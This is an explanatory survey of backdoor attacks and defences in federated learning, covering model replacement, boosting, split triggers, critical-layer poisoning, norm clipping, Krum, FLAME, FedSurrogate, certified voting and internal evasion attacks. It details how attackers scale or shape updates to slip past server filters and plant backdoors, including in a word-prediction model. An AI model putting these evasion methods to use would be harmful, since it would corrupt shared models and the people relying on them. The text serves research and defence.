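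When the server averages fully, $\eta = n/m$ and the required factor is $m$, the number of clients in the round. An attacker must scale its update by 1,000 in a round of 1,000 phones, but only by 10 in a consortium of ten hospitals. An update this large is easy to spot if the server can see it. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, 2019) examined norm clipping, a defence that shortens any update whose length exceeds a limit. Bagdasaryan and colleagues anticipated such checks and also made their updates look ordinary by penalising the backdoored model during training for anything the server might flag as unusual.

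### The experiments of 2018

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tried model replacement on two tasks that were standard in federated learning at the time.

| | Image classification | Word prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Data | CIFAR-10, unevenly divided | One month of Reddit posts |
| Clients in total / per round | 100 / 10 | 83,293 / 100 |
| Model | ResNet-18, 2.7 million weights | LSTM, 10 million weights |
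| Local passes: honest / attacker | 2 / 6 | 2 / 10 |
| Learning rate: honest / attacker | 0.1 / 0.05, then lower | 20 / 2 |
| Global learning rate $\eta$ | 1 | 800 |
| Scaling factor $\gamma$ | 100 | 100 |

The backdoors were semantic. On CIFAR-10, the attacker wanted the model to label three kinds of cars as birds: green cars (30 pictures in the dataset), cars with racing stripes (21) and cars in front of a striped wall (12). It trained on all but three pictures of each kind, mixed with correctly labelled pictures so that its model stayed accurate on everything else. On Reddit, the attacker wanted the model to complete a sentence such as "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". It put the completed sentence at the end of ordinary text sequences and trained only on the prediction of the last word.

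In both tasks, one malicious client using model replacement in one round immediately raised backdoor accuracy to almost 100% without reducing main-task accuracy. Data poisoning by one client in one round did not introduce the backdoor at all. A single scaled update could also introduce ten word backdoors at once, each with an accuracy of at least 90%, while reducing main-task accuracy by less than one percentage point.

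A second set of experiments varied the share of clients that the attacker controlled and averaged backdoor accuracy over 100 rounds. On CIFAR-10, an attacker with 1% of the clients did as well as a data-poisoning attacker with 20%. On Reddit, 8 compromised participants out of about 80,000 were enough to reach an average backdoor accuracy of 50%. By comparison, the model predicted ordinary next words correctly at most 20% of the time.

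The paper gives two figures for how many participants data poisoning needs to match this: 400 in the introduction and 2.5% of participants, which would be about 2,000, in the results section. Model replacement therefore needed either 50 or 250 times fewer participants. The server makes 10,000 selections in 100 rounds, so it would select the eight compromised participants about once in total, compared with about 48 times for 400 participants and about 240 times for 2,000. On either figure, data poisoning needs dozens of selections to match the effect of one selection with model replacement.

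The near-perfect accuracy on images was measured under narrow conditions. The test set for each backdoor consisted of 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of only three photographs, so it gives little evidence of how the model would treat a green car in an entirely new picture. The experimenters also made sure that no honest client held pictures with the backdoor feature. They report that the attack still succeeds when honest clients hold similar pictures, but that the model forgets the backdoor faster. In Sun's experiments, by contrast, honest clients may hold correctly labelled examples of the inputs under attack.

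Pixel-pattern backdoors also worked, but they needed much more data. The attacker had to train on 20,000 ordinary images, about 30 times as many as an honest client used. With fewer, the model overfitted and labelled most pictures as birds. A real client is unlikely to have that many images of its own, although it might collect them elsewhere.

### How long the backdoor lasted

After the attacked round, Bagdasaryan and colleagues continued training for another 95 rounds with only honest clients. Backdoor accuracy gradually declined. The striped-wall backdoor lasted longer than the green-car one, probably because green cars look more like the honest clients' pictures. Among the word backdoors, those with a common opening such as "like driving" or a rare final word such as "Jeep" faded fastest. Even a backdoor with both still worked more than 20 rounds later.

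The accuracy of the image backdoors dropped soon after the attack and then recovered. The attacker had used a low learning rate to find a backdoored model close to the current global model, but most other models nearby did not contain the backdoor. Honest clients used a higher learning rate and first moved the global model away from the attacker's solution. Later it often converged to another solution that contained the backdoor. A higher learning rate for the attacker would have avoided the initial drop but risked producing a model that looked suspiciously different. The word backdoors showed no such drop. In the model they targeted, 94% of the weights belong to the vectors that represent individual words, and a client changes only the vectors of words that occur in its own text.

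In a word-prediction run of 10,000 rounds, backdoors planted in the very early rounds disappeared quickly, while those planted after round 1,000 tended to stay for a long time. Early on, all clients' updates carry the same common patterns and together overwrite the backdoor. Later, their updates mostly reflect individual habits and cancel out, which helps the backdoor survive and also makes the derivation accurate.

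The global learning rate may have made the image backdoors look more durable than they would be under full averaging. With 100 clients and ten per round, full averaging requires $\eta = 10$, but the CIFAR-10 experiments used $\eta = 1$. Each round without the attacker therefore moved the global model only a tenth of the way towards the average of the local models, which probably made the backdoor fade more slowly. The Reddit experiments used almost full averaging, so this concern does not apply to them.

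### Boosting and the dispute over forgetting

Bhagoji and colleagues used a similar method, which they call boosting, to make the model classify the sandal as a sneaker. In their federation, the server weights each client's update by $\alpha_m$, the client's share of the training data, so the malicious client multiplies its update by $1/\alpha_m$. With ten clients holding equal amounts of data, the factor is 10, the same as for model replacement under full averaging.

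Model replacement and boosting differ in what they scale up. In model replacement, the attacker trains on ordinary and backdoor examples together and scales up the whole resulting update. In the basic form of boosting, the attacker trains only on the input it wants the model to misclassify. In a more elaborate form, the attacker also trains on ordinary data, but boosts only the part of the update that serves the attack. Bhagoji and colleagues argue that boosting everything harms the main task because it magnifies the client's ordinary training too.

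Boosting took a few rounds to work fully. The global model's confidence in the wrong label was 0.63 in the second round, 0.93 in the third and 0.99 in the fourth. The attacker could speed this up by estimating the honest clients' updates, which the derivation of model replacement leaves out. It assumed these updates would be the same as in the previous round, and started its own training from the model it predicted they would produce. This raised confidence in the second round from 0.63 to 0.82.

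Each group criticised the other's method. Bagdasaryan and colleagues describe boosting as raising the learning rate on the backdoor examples. They say this causes catastrophic forgetting, so the attacker has to take part in every round to maintain the backdoor. They also say the method does not converge for large networks, and they argue that the attacker should lower its learning rate instead. Bhagoji and colleagues reply that model replacement is "ineffective when the model has not converged".

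Boosting an update by a factor of 10 is the same as multiplying the learning rate by 10 if the attacker takes a single step of plain gradient descent. But in the boosting experiments, the client takes several steps at a normal learning rate and then multiplies the result. An attacker using model replacement also scales the update after training, but Bagdasaryan and colleagues train the attacker's model at a lower learning rate than the honest ones. This keeps $X$ close to $G^t$ and so makes the scaled update shorter.

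The evidence on forgetting is incomplete because the malicious client in the ten-client runs of Bhagoji and colleagues took part in every round, so these runs cannot show whether the misclassification would have lasted after the client left. On convergence, the timing experiment of Bagdasaryan and colleagues gives their critics some support, since early backdoors faded quickly. But those backdoors did work briefly, and an attacker present in every round could renew them. Settling the matter would require running both attacks on the same task, which neither paper does in its main experiments.

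### Triggers split among several clients

An attacker who controls several clients can give them all the same trigger or divide the trigger among them. *DBA* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proposed dividing it, and called this a distributed backdoor attack. In the paper's image experiments, the full trigger is four small bars. Each of four malicious clients adds one bar to some of its training images and relabels those images as the target class. At prediction time, the attacker applies all four bars together, a combination that no client trained on.

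Xie and colleagues compared splitting a trigger among several attackers with having a single attacker train on the complete trigger. They used loan records and three image datasets, and kept the total number of altered pixels or features about equal. When the attackers took part in every round instead of relying on a single scaled update, the split trigger always had the higher success rate. In another test, each attacker sent one scaled update. On MNIST, the four clients with pieces of the trigger sent theirs in rounds 12, 14, 16 and 18, and the single attacker sent its update in round 18. Fifty rounds later, the success rate was 89% for the split trigger and 21% for the complete one.

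Scaling lowered main-task accuracy in these experiments. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, a factor of 110 reduced it to 2.75% in the round of the attack, although accuracy generally recovered after further training. The attack also failed when all four clients sent their scaled updates in the same round, because the combined updates overshot the target. In the one-weight example, four updates of 40 would move the weight from 0.50 to 2.10, far past the target of 0.90. Colluding clients can avoid this by taking turns, or by dividing one scaled update among themselves, as the attackers did in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' work.

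In the comparison by Xie and colleagues, four attackers use the split trigger but only one uses the complete trigger, so two things change at once. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 19 studies of distributed backdoors and found none that compared split and complete triggers with the same number of attackers. They then ran this comparison in a federation of 100 clients with ten per round. The first condition had one attacker using the complete trigger, the second had four attackers each using the complete trigger, and the third had four attackers each using one piece of it.

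Their CIFAR-10 replication of the test with scaled updates explains the original result. After 100 rounds of honest training, four clients that each had a piece of the trigger retained a success rate 8.5 percentage points higher than that of one attacker who had sent a single update, which agrees with Xie and colleagues. But four clients with the complete trigger retained a rate 22.8 points higher than the single attacker's, so splitting the trigger made the attack worse. One client that sent the complete trigger four times came within 6.1 points of the four clients that each sent it once. The advantage therefore came from injecting the trigger four times, not from splitting it.

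Without scaling, too, adding attackers affected the success rate more than splitting the trigger among them. Adding attackers raised the success rate in every configuration that Lian and colleagues measured, by between 7.5 and 83.4 points on average. Splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed it by between −16.5 and +18.5 points when the split-trigger and whole-trigger attacks had the same opportunity to tune their training. On small networks, the split trigger trailed the whole one by up to 56 points when the attackers made only two local passes over their data, but caught up when they made more.

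The finding that more attackers always help the attack seems to contradict Zawad and colleagues, who saw no clear pattern as they varied the number of attackers and the amount of poisoned data. But they kept the total number of poisoned examples fixed when they added attackers, whereas each additional attacker in the newer study brought its own poisoned examples. Zawad and colleagues also varied which classes the malicious clients held, which often mattered more than the number of attackers.

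Lian and colleagues found that splitting the trigger did help when the pieces lay far apart. With one bar in each corner of the image, the split trigger beat the complete one in every run on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a dataset of traffic signs. Xie and colleagues had found that corners were a poor layout for a split trigger, and suggested that a network which processes images in small patches cannot connect such distant pieces. Both findings can be true, because Xie and colleagues compared split triggers with different spacing, while Lian and colleagues compared a split trigger with a complete one. The corner layout may make both kinds of attack harder, but affect the split trigger less.

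Lian and colleagues also found that a model trained on pieces of a trigger usually does not need all of them. The best single piece typically achieved 86% of the full trigger's success rate, compared with 19% in models whose attackers had trained on the complete trigger. The attackers had in effect planted several triggers that each worked on their own. The experiments used image patches and a server with plain averaging, and Lian and colleagues label the corner tests and the replication as exploratory because they added them after the main experiment.

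## Clipping, filtering and the dispute over horizontal backdoors

In the attacks described so far, the server averaged whatever its clients sent. A server can also scale down, reject or outvote suspicious updates. Researchers have disagreed since 2019 about whether these defenses stop backdoors. Much of the disagreement stems from different assumptions about how many clients the attacker controls and whether honest clients hold data that contradicts the backdoor.

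### Clipping and noise

Model replacement depends on scaling up an update, which also increases its norm, the length of the update as a vector. Sun tested norm clipping, which keeps this norm within a limit $M$. The server replaces client $i$'s update $u_i$ with

$$\bar{u}_i = \frac{u_i}{\max\left(1,\ \|u_i\|/M\right)}$$

For an update no longer than $M$, the denominator is 1 and the update stays the same. A longer update keeps its direction but shrinks to length $M$.

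In the one-weight example of model replacement, the attacker sends an update of 40 to move a weight from 0.50 to 0.90, and the server multiplies it by 1/100. If the server first clips the update to 2, the weight moves by only 2/100 = 0.02, to 0.52. The attacker would need 20 such updates to reach 0.90, even if honest clients did not reverse them.

A server could also discard long updates. Sun assumes that the attacker knows the limit and stays within it, so discarding and clipping have the same effect. The attacker stays within the limit by using projected gradient descent. It repeatedly trains its model on the backdoor and pulls the model back whenever it has moved further than $M/\beta$ from the global model. The attacker then multiplies its update by $\beta$, so the scaled update is never longer than $M$.

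Sun ran the tests on EMNIST, a set of handwritten digits sorted by writer. Each of the 3,383 writers was a client with about 100 images, and the server selected 30 clients per round. The attacker wanted the model to classify certain writers' sevens as ones. The main tests targeted 30 writers, who had about 300 such images in total, and honest clients could hold correctly labelled examples of the same sevens. The attacker controlled either 3.3% of the clients (about 112) or 0.33% (about 11), which averages one malicious client per round or one every ten rounds.

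In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had a norm below 2. With an attacker in every round, a norm limit of 3 stopped the backdoor and left main-task accuracy almost unchanged, but a limit of 5 did not stop it. With 30 clients per round, the attacker scales its update by about 30, so it must find a backdoored model within a distance of 0.1 of the global model under a limit of 3, or within 0.17 under a limit of 5.

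Adding random noise to every weight weakened the attack further at the limit of 5, with little harm to the main task. Sun took the idea from differential privacy but used less noise than a meaningful privacy guarantee requires. The paper gives 0.025 as the variance of the noise in one place and as the standard deviation in another. A variance of 0.025 would mean a standard deviation of 0.16, about six times as much noise.

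Even without any defence, the attack also weakened when the attacker controlled less than 1% of the clients. Targeting more writers made the attack harder, because the model had to misclassify more styles of handwriting and more honest clients held examples that corrected the model.

These results come from one small network and one dataset, and Sun offers no rule for choosing the limit or the noise. Sun also points out that an attacker who can plan over several rounds might find a better strategy.

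### Backdoors that honest clients do not contradict

Wang and colleagues subtitled their paper "Yes, You Really Can" in answer to the question in Sun's title of whether one can really backdoor federated learning. Their edge-case backdoors use inputs that few honest clients hold, such as images of Southwest Airlines planes and Swedish sevens.

For the sevens, Wang and colleagues kept Sun's setup of 3,383 clients with 30 per round. To test defences, they let one malicious client take part every ten rounds, the rate in Sun's 0.33% condition. The attacker mixed 66 Swedish sevens, labelled "1", with 100 ordinary digits. The server clipped at 2, a tighter limit than any of Sun's, but the limits are not strictly comparable because the networks differ. Wang and colleagues also attacked an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and a model that classifies tweets as positive or negative.

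Data poisoning, projected gradient descent, and projected gradient descent followed by scaling all worked against clipping. Clipping slowed the data-poisoning attacker, but the attacker kept returning and gradually built up the backdoor.

In the one-weight example, the backdoor's progress depends on whether honest clients contradict it. Suppose the attacker gets one clipped update of 2 into every tenth round, moving the weight by 0.02 each time. If honest clients leave the weight alone, it reaches 0.90 after 20 of these updates, or about 200 rounds. If honest training instead removes 5% of the attacker's progress in every round, about 40% of it is gone by the attacker's next update. The weight then settles into a cycle and never rises above 0.55.

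Wang and colleagues tested this by giving some of the rare examples, with correct labels, to honest clients. On all five tasks, the attack weakened as the honest clients' share rose from none to 50% and then to 90%. At 50% it was still relatively strong, even though in the word-prediction task this meant placing a correct version of the attacker's sentence 40,000 times among 80,000 clients.

Attackers who made up 0.5% to 1% of all clients could plant these backdoors. When they participated less often, the attack took longer but still succeeded if training went on long enough. Smaller networks were harder to backdoor but less accurate on the main task.

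Two later results in *FAROS* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) do not support the view that clipping and a little noise are enough against the edge-case attack with projected gradient descent. The simulations used 200 clients, with 20 per round. On CIFAR-10, clipping with noise cut the attack success rate from 63.7% to 15.8%, but main-task accuracy fell from 88.2% to 72.1%. On EMNIST, accuracy hardly changed, but the success rate only fell from 88.4% to 85.0%.

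The findings of Sun and of Wang and colleagues are compatible if each applies only to the backdoors tested. Clipping can stop an attacker who wants the model to misread inputs that honest clients also hold, but it does much less against rare inputs. An attacker who targets rare inputs also gains less, because few people will ever give the model inputs such as Swedish church records. Wang and colleagues accept this but argue that the danger is harm to small groups, such as people with unusual handwriting or traditional dress.

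### How many clients can an attacker control?

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues argue in *Back to the Drawing Board* (2022) that research on poisoning assumes more compromised clients than an attacker could realistically control in a production system, and that simple defences with little overhead make such systems highly robust in practice.

Their analysis concentrates on untargeted attacks, which try to make the model worse at everything. An untargeted attacker has to overcome the honest clients' influence on the inputs they train on, whereas a backdoor attacker can choose inputs that are missing from their data. The conclusion about robustness therefore does not carry over to backdoors, but the objection to the assumed numbers still applies.

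Sun considers ten million phones a realistic size for a federation. At that size, Sun's two conditions would require 330,000 or 33,000 compromised phones, and 0.5%, the low end of the range in Wang and colleagues' experiments, would require 50,000.

The share of compromised clients matters most when the server clips. Suppose that the server averages fully and gives every client equal weight, and that attackers make up a share $\epsilon$ of the clients. A round with $m$ clients then contains $\epsilon m$ attackers on average, and each can move the model by at most $M/m$. Together they move it by at most

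$$\epsilon m \cdot \frac{M}{m} = \epsilon M$$

per round on average, whatever the size of the round. With $M=3$, Sun's stronger attacker can move the model by about 0.1 per round. An attacker with 1,000 phones out of ten million can move it by 0.0003, and needs 330 rounds to cover the same distance. Since training may last thousands of rounds, that is not impossible, but the backdoor would have to be one that honest clients leave almost untouched.

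The objection is much weaker without clipping, because one phone can then replace the model in a single round. It also does not apply to small consortia, where one dishonest hospital among ten makes up 10% of the federation, a share that would be unrealistic for phones.

### Robust averaging and filtering

Clipping limits what each client contributes to an ordinary average. Robust averaging replaces the average with a statistic that is less sensitive to extreme values. A trimmed mean, for example, sorts the clients' values for each weight, drops the largest and the smallest, and averages the rest. If nine clients send 0.1 and an attacker sends 40, the ordinary average is 4.09 and the trimmed mean is 0.1. Another option is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. Neither helps much against an attacker whose update lies among the honest ones.

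Filtering tries to identify malicious updates and leave them out. Krum, a widely used method, gives each update a score

$$s(i)=\sum_{j\in N(i)}\|u_i-u_j\|^2$$

where $N(i)$ is the set of updates closest to $u_i$. A low score means that an update has close neighbours. Krum keeps only the update with the lowest score, while Multi-Krum averages several low-scoring ones.

Other filters look for different signs of an attack. FoolsGold penalises clients whose updates are too similar, on the theory that colluding attackers push the model in the same direction. FLAME clusters updates by similarity, clips them and adds noise. FLTrust compares each update with one that the server computes on its own clean data, which many operators do not have.

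In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, Krum and Multi-Krum usually rejected clients that simply trained on poisoned data, because this training moved their models far from the global model. An attacker who used projected gradient descent to stay close to the global model evaded both filters. Krum could even strengthen the attack, because if it selects the attacker's update, that update alone determines the new global model, and the attacker achieves model replacement without scaling the update.

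Hu and colleagues report results with the same contrast. On CIFAR-10, Multi-Krum reduced the success rate of model replacement from 65.2% to 2.9%, but it reduced the success rate of the edge-case attack only from 63.7% to 56.7%. A defence that works against long, scaled updates may therefore offer little protection against an attacker who keeps updates short.

FAROS, the defence that Hu and colleagues propose, is designed to make hidden differences between updates easier to detect before filtering. The server normalises each update and raises the size of every number in it to a power greater than 1, which widens the gap between large and small changes. It uses a higher power when the updates look alike, since that may indicate a stealthy attack, and a lower one when they are spread out. It then finds a core group of clients whose updates are most similar to everyone else's, averages their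 updates, and keeps only the clients whose updates are closest to this average.

FAROS reduced the success rate of the edge-case attack to 2.7% on CIFAR-10 and 3.8% on EMNIST according to the paper's results table, but to 4.7% and 5.8% according to its text. Both pairs of figures are far below the undefended rates. In the table, main-task accuracy is within about 2.5 percentage points of an undefended model's. Scope, the earlier method that FAROS modifies, achieved 5.1% on CIFAR-10, so FAROS roughly halves that rate if the table is correct but barely improves on it if the text is.

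### Honest clients with unusual data

A filter that rejects unusual updates also rejects honest clients whose data is unusual. To measure this, Wang and colleagues gave ten honest clients correctly labelled pictures of Southwest planes and tracked which updates Krum accepted during training. Krum never accepted an update from any of the ten. Multi-Krum occasionally did, but only when several of them took part in the same round, because their updates then resembled each other.

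In a second experiment, they divided CIFAR-10 evenly among 90 clients and gave one honest client an additional 588 pictures of planes from another airline, WOW. An attacker took part in 50 consecutive rounds. Krum excluded the attacker, but it also excluded the client with the WOW planes, and the finished model was poor at recognising them. Without Krum, the model learned to recognise the WOW planes but also learned the backdoor.

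Similarly, enough noise to suppress the backdoor reduced accuracy on all images, especially the rare planes. In each case, the server lacked the information to distinguish a client with rare data from a client with false labels, because both sent updates that moved the model in a direction no other client's did.

This trade-off is worse when clients' data differ widely, as they do on phones and in hospitals that treat different groups of patients. Tests that divide a dataset evenly among clients can therefore make a filter look better than it would be in practice.

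### What makes a backdoor last

An attacker may lose access to the federation while honest clients continue training. Whether the backdoor survives depends on how much this training changes the weights the backdoor uses.

An attacker can make a backdoor more durable by changing only the weights that honest training hardly moves. *Neurotoxin* (2022), by Zhang, Panda and colleagues, introduced an attack of this kind, which *FedSurrogate* (2026), by Abacha, Teo and colleagues, describes in its review of earlier work. The attacker finds the weights that have recently had the smallest gradients and confines its update to them.

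Suppose that a backdoor shifts one busy weight and one quiet weight by 0.40 each. Honest training removes 10% of the remaining shift in the busy weight per round, but only 1% in the quiet one. After 50 rounds, a shift of 0.002 remains in the busy weight and 0.24 in the quiet one. A backdoor that relies on the quiet weight may therefore still work after one that relies on the busy weight has disappeared. However, using only quiet weights leaves the attacker fewer places to hide the backdoor.

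Zhuang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Federated Learning by Poisoning Backdoor-Critical Layers*, trained a clean copy and a backdoored copy of a five-layer network and swapped layers between them to find where the backdoor sits. Replacing one particular layer of the backdoored copy with its clean counterpart disabled the backdoor, and inserting the backdoored version of that layer into the clean copy made the backdoor work there. No other layer had this effect.

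An attacker can search for such critical layers on its own device:

1. It trains a clean model from the current global model, and then trains a copy of it further on poisoned data.
2. It replaces one layer of the poisoned model at a time with the clean version, and ranks the layers by how far the attack success rate falls.
3. It inserts poisoned layers into the clean model in that order, until the backdoor works almost as well as in the fully poisoned model.

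The attacker then submits a model that is clean everywhere except in the critical layers. To get this model past a filter, the attacker simulates the server's selection using clean models trained by the clients it controls. If the model fails this simulated selection, the attacker poisons fewer layers and tries again.

Zhuang and colleagues tested this with 100 clients, ten of them malicious, with ten clients taking part in each round. On CIFAR-10 with unevenly divided data and a ResNet-18 network, Multi-Krum accepted 3% of the updates from clients that poisoned the whole model. When the malicious clients poisoned only critical layers, it accepted 93% of their updates and only 34% of honest ones. The average attack success rate was 90% for poisoning critical layers, compared with 4% for poisoning the whole model. FLAME also accepted 93% of the malicious updates in the critical-layer attack,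 and the average success rate was again 90%.

A control experiment confirms that the choice of layers matters. When the attackers poisoned the same number of other layers, FLAME accepted 98.5% of their updates, but the backdoor worked only 3% of the time in one network and 46% in another. Poisoning the critical layers raised the backdoor's success rates to 84% and 90%.

These experiments test whether the server accepts the attack while malicious clients remain in the federation, not how long the backdoor lasts after they leave. Concentrating a backdoor in a few layers could make it easier to hide without making it last longer, unless honest training also happens to change those layers very little. Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge that strict filters still catch the attack when it relies on strong scaling, so it suits an attacker who can take part repeatedly rather than one who gets a single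 chance.

### A defence that looks at critical layers

FedSurrogate uses the same observation for defence. In a network with millions of weights, a backdoor confined to a few layers barely changes the overall distance between updates. Abacha and colleagues therefore have the server measure how much clients' updates differ in each layer, by averaging the angle between updates over all pairs of clients. The server then clusters the clients using only the five layers where their updates differ most.

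The server treats the largest cluster as the trusted group. It then uses each client's record over past rounds to remove attackers from this group and readmit honest clients that the clustering excluded. If a client still looks malicious, the server replaces its suspicious layers with those of the most similar trusted client and gives the result a weight of 0.3 in the average. Clients that the server flags by mistake can therefore still contribute through their other layers.

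The published description of the second check contradicts itself. Abacha and colleagues say that honest clients have high scores, but their rules remove trusted clients with unusually high scores and readmit suspected clients with low ones. Anyone reproducing the method would have to consult the code.

Abacha and colleagues tested it with 20 clients, all taking part in every round. Four were malicious and put a trigger on 30% of their data. The next table gives results for CIFAR-10 when each attacker used the complete trigger. It covers FoolsGold, FLAME and three recent filters. AlignIns compares the directions and signs of updates, FLShield checks updates against data held by trusted participants, and Snowball uses clustering. They ran Snowball without its usual warm-up stage, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

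| Defence | Malicious clients caught | Honest clients wrongly flagged | Attack success rate | Main-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 99.8% | 90.3% |
| FoolsGold | 62.0% | 42.1% | 70.4% | 87.3% |
| FLShield | 12.5% | 9.3% | 99.7% | 90.1% |
| AlignIns | 33.5% | 40.3% | 87.8% | 87.8% |
| Snowball | 100% | 87.6% | 5.0% | 69.9% |
| FLAME | 99.8% | 31.9% | 1.9% | 83.2% |
| FedSurrogate | 99.8% | 9.1% | 1.6% | 87.9% |

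FLAME and FedSurrogate both stopped the backdoor, but FLAME wrongly flagged about five of the 16 honest clients in a typical round, compared with one or two for FedSurrogate. Losing those clients' data lowered FLAME's accuracy. The accuracy gap was wider on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Averaged over three attacks, accuracy there was 56.8% with FLAME, 66.7% with FedSurrogate and 69.8% without a defence.

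FedSurrogate kept the success rates of all three attacks (the complete trigger, a trigger split among the attackers, and Neurotoxin) below 2.1% on four image datasets. Because the attackers took part in every round, the Neurotoxin test shows that the server can detect the attack but does not measure how long the backdoor would last after they stopped.

Abacha and colleagues also tested their defence against the critical-layer attack of Zhuang and colleagues. On CIFAR-10 the attack's success rate was 1.1%, but the server flagged 16.4% of honest clients, above the 10% ceiling that they claim in their abstract for all attack types. They also designed two attacks with full knowledge of the defence, and the success rates stayed below 2.6%. This result would be more convincing if another group had designed the attacks, since AlignIns and FLShield, which are also recent defences, both failed here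 when a rival group tested them.

The defence works only up to a certain number of attackers. With seven malicious clients out of 20, the attack's success rate stayed below 1.6%. It rose to 15.3% with eight and 74.9% with nine, although honest clients were still in the majority. Increasing the federation to 100 clients, with the same share of attackers, did not weaken the defence. But all 100 took part in every round, so each built up the record that the second check needs. In a federation of millions of phones, a client may take part only once and never build up that record.

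### What secure aggregation rules out

Krum, FLAME, FAROS and FedSurrogate all compare individual updates, so the server cannot run them as designed under secure aggregation, which hides those updates to protect users. Without further cryptography, an operator has to choose between this protection and inspecting updates to find attackers.

The server can add noise to the sum of the updates, but it cannot clip individual updates because it cannot see them. If each phone clips its own update instead, a malicious phone can skip the step. Sun suggests range proofs, which let a client prove that its update is within the limit without revealing the update. In 2019, making these proofs efficient enough for federated learning was still an open problem.

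Voting partly avoids this problem. The server divides the clients into groups, trains a separate model in each, and decides each prediction by a vote across the models. The server needs each group's model but not each client's update, so secure aggregation could in principle run within the groups.

Voting also allows a provable guarantee against any attack by a limited number of malicious clients. Suppose 20 groups vote on a picture of a seven, and 16 choose "7" and four choose "1". If each client belongs to one group, five malicious clients can corrupt at most five groups. In the worst case, five votes move from "7" to "1" and "7" still wins by 11 to 9, but a sixth malicious client could force a tie.

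In general, each attacker can reduce the margin between the correct answer and its closest rival by at most two votes. A prediction is therefore safe from $m$ attackers if

$$\Delta(x)\ge 2m$$

where $\Delta(x)$ is the margin for input $x$ when all clients are honest, minus one vote if the tie-breaking rule favours the rival. The share of test inputs that meet this condition is the certified accuracy for $m$ attackers.

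FLCert, an earlier voting method, assigns clients to groups at random. This works poorly when clients hold very different data, because a group may by chance have no examples of some classes. *CARVY-FL* (Nakada, Nakamura and colleagues, 2026) instead spreads clients with similar data across different groups. Before forming the groups, the server estimates which clients have similar data from the update each one sends after training for one pass over its data.

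Nakada and colleagues tested this on MNIST with 100 clients, each holding 50 pictures of only two digits. With 20 groups, certified accuracy stayed above 80% for up to five malicious clients, compared with two for FLCert. Without attackers, the two methods were about equally accurate, at 90.2% and 89.7%. The paper also reports that a single global model's certified accuracy drops to nearly zero with one attacker, but this follows from the proof's assumption that an attacker fully controls its group, because with one model all clients are in the same group.

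They also ran an actual attack that combined a trigger with model replacement. One to three malicious clients were enough to bring the success rate close to 100% against a single global model. With eight attackers, CARVY-FL reduced the success rate on MNIST by about 50% relative to FLCert. With ten or eleven, it sometimes did worse than FLCert, because the experimenters had spread the attackers over as many of CARVY-FL's groups as possible, which gave them half the votes. FLCert assigned clients at random, so some attackers landed in the same group and controlled fewer votes.

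The mixed grouping creates a gap in the guarantee. The proof requires that a malicious client affect only its own group, but in CARVY-FL the groups depend on the updates that clients send at the start. An attacker who sends a misleading update can change how the server sorts the clients, and may change the membership of several groups. Nakada and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can influence their own placement, but the certified figures come from training runs without attackers, so they do not account for this. FLCert avoids the problem because its groups depend only on client identifiers. CARVY-FL also requires the server to see each client's initial update, which secure aggregation would prevent.

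Voting has other drawbacks. Each group's model learns from only a fraction of the data, and every prediction requires running all the models. Nakada and colleagues tested only MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, where even a small group can learn the task reasonably well. The guarantee also covers an absolute number of malicious clients rather than a proportion. Protection against five is valuable in a federation of 100 organisations, but on a network of ten million phones, a modest amount of malware would give an attacker control of more than five.

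## Adversarial examples made by a client of a horizontal system

Filters and clipping act on the updates that clients send, but a client can create adversarial examples without leaving any sign of an attack in its updates. It can train honestly, keep the model that the server sends to every client, and work out on its own device which small changes to an input make that model err. For example, if a federation trains a spam filter, one member can use its copy to write messages that get past the other members' copies.

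Kim, Madaan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning*, call this an internal evasion attack. Neither the server nor the other clients can detect it during training, because the attacker makes the adversarial examples locally after training ends. The attack needs only one client, so it avoids the objection to poisoning that an attacker would have to compromise an unrealistic number of phones.

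The attacker needs the model's weights. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Federated Learning* (Li, Gao and Wang, 2023) points out that an app such as Gboard may encrypt or isolate the local training, so a phone's owner would have to break into the app to extract the model. A hospital that trains on its own servers could probably extract it much more easily.

### Computing the perturbation

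The attacker looks for the change $\delta$ that raises the model's loss the most without exceeding a size limit $\varepsilon$:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \ell\big(f_w(x+\delta),\,y\big)$$

Here $y$ is the correct label of the input $x$. For a small change, the loss rises by about $\delta\cdot\nabla_x\ell$, where $\nabla_x\ell$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. If the limit applies to each feature separately, the best choice is to move every feature by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that its gradient indicates:

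$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x\ell)$$

The fast gradient sign method changes the input in one step and needs only one gradient. Projected gradient descent, applied here to the input instead of the model's weights, takes several smaller steps, computes a new gradient for each, and keeps the total change within the same limit.

Suppose a spam filter multiplies three features of a message by the weights $(2, -1, 0.5)$, adds the results, subtracts 0.8 and marks the message as spam if the score is positive. A message with features $(0.6, 0.3, 0.4)$ scores $1.2-0.3+0.2-0.8=0.3$, so the filter catches it. The attacker may change each feature by at most 0.1. Lowering the first and third and raising the second gives $(0.5, 0.4, 0.3)$, which scores −0.05 and gets through. Changing only one feature would not have been enough, since that lowers the score by at most 0.2. An image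 has thousands of pixels, so changes too small to notice can add up to a large effect.

### When clients run different models

Under federated averaging, all clients have the same weights, so a message that evades the attacker's filter also evades every other client's. In personalised federated learning, clients train together but each ends up with a model adapted to its own data. The attacker then has to compute the perturbation on its own model, and the perturbation may not transfer to the victim's.

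Suppose the victim's filter has the weights $(2, 1, 0.5)$ and subtracts 1.4. It also gives the original message a score of 0.3. The altered message scores 0.15 and is still spam, because raising the second feature, which lowered the score in the other filter, increases it in this one.

Kim and colleagues compared three ways of training with 40 clients whose data differed. Federated averaging produced one shared model. In local training, each client trained its own model alone. The third method, FedEM, is a personalised method that treats each client's data as a mixture of a few underlying distributions (three in these experiments). The clients jointly train one component model for each distribution, and each client combines these models in its own proportions.

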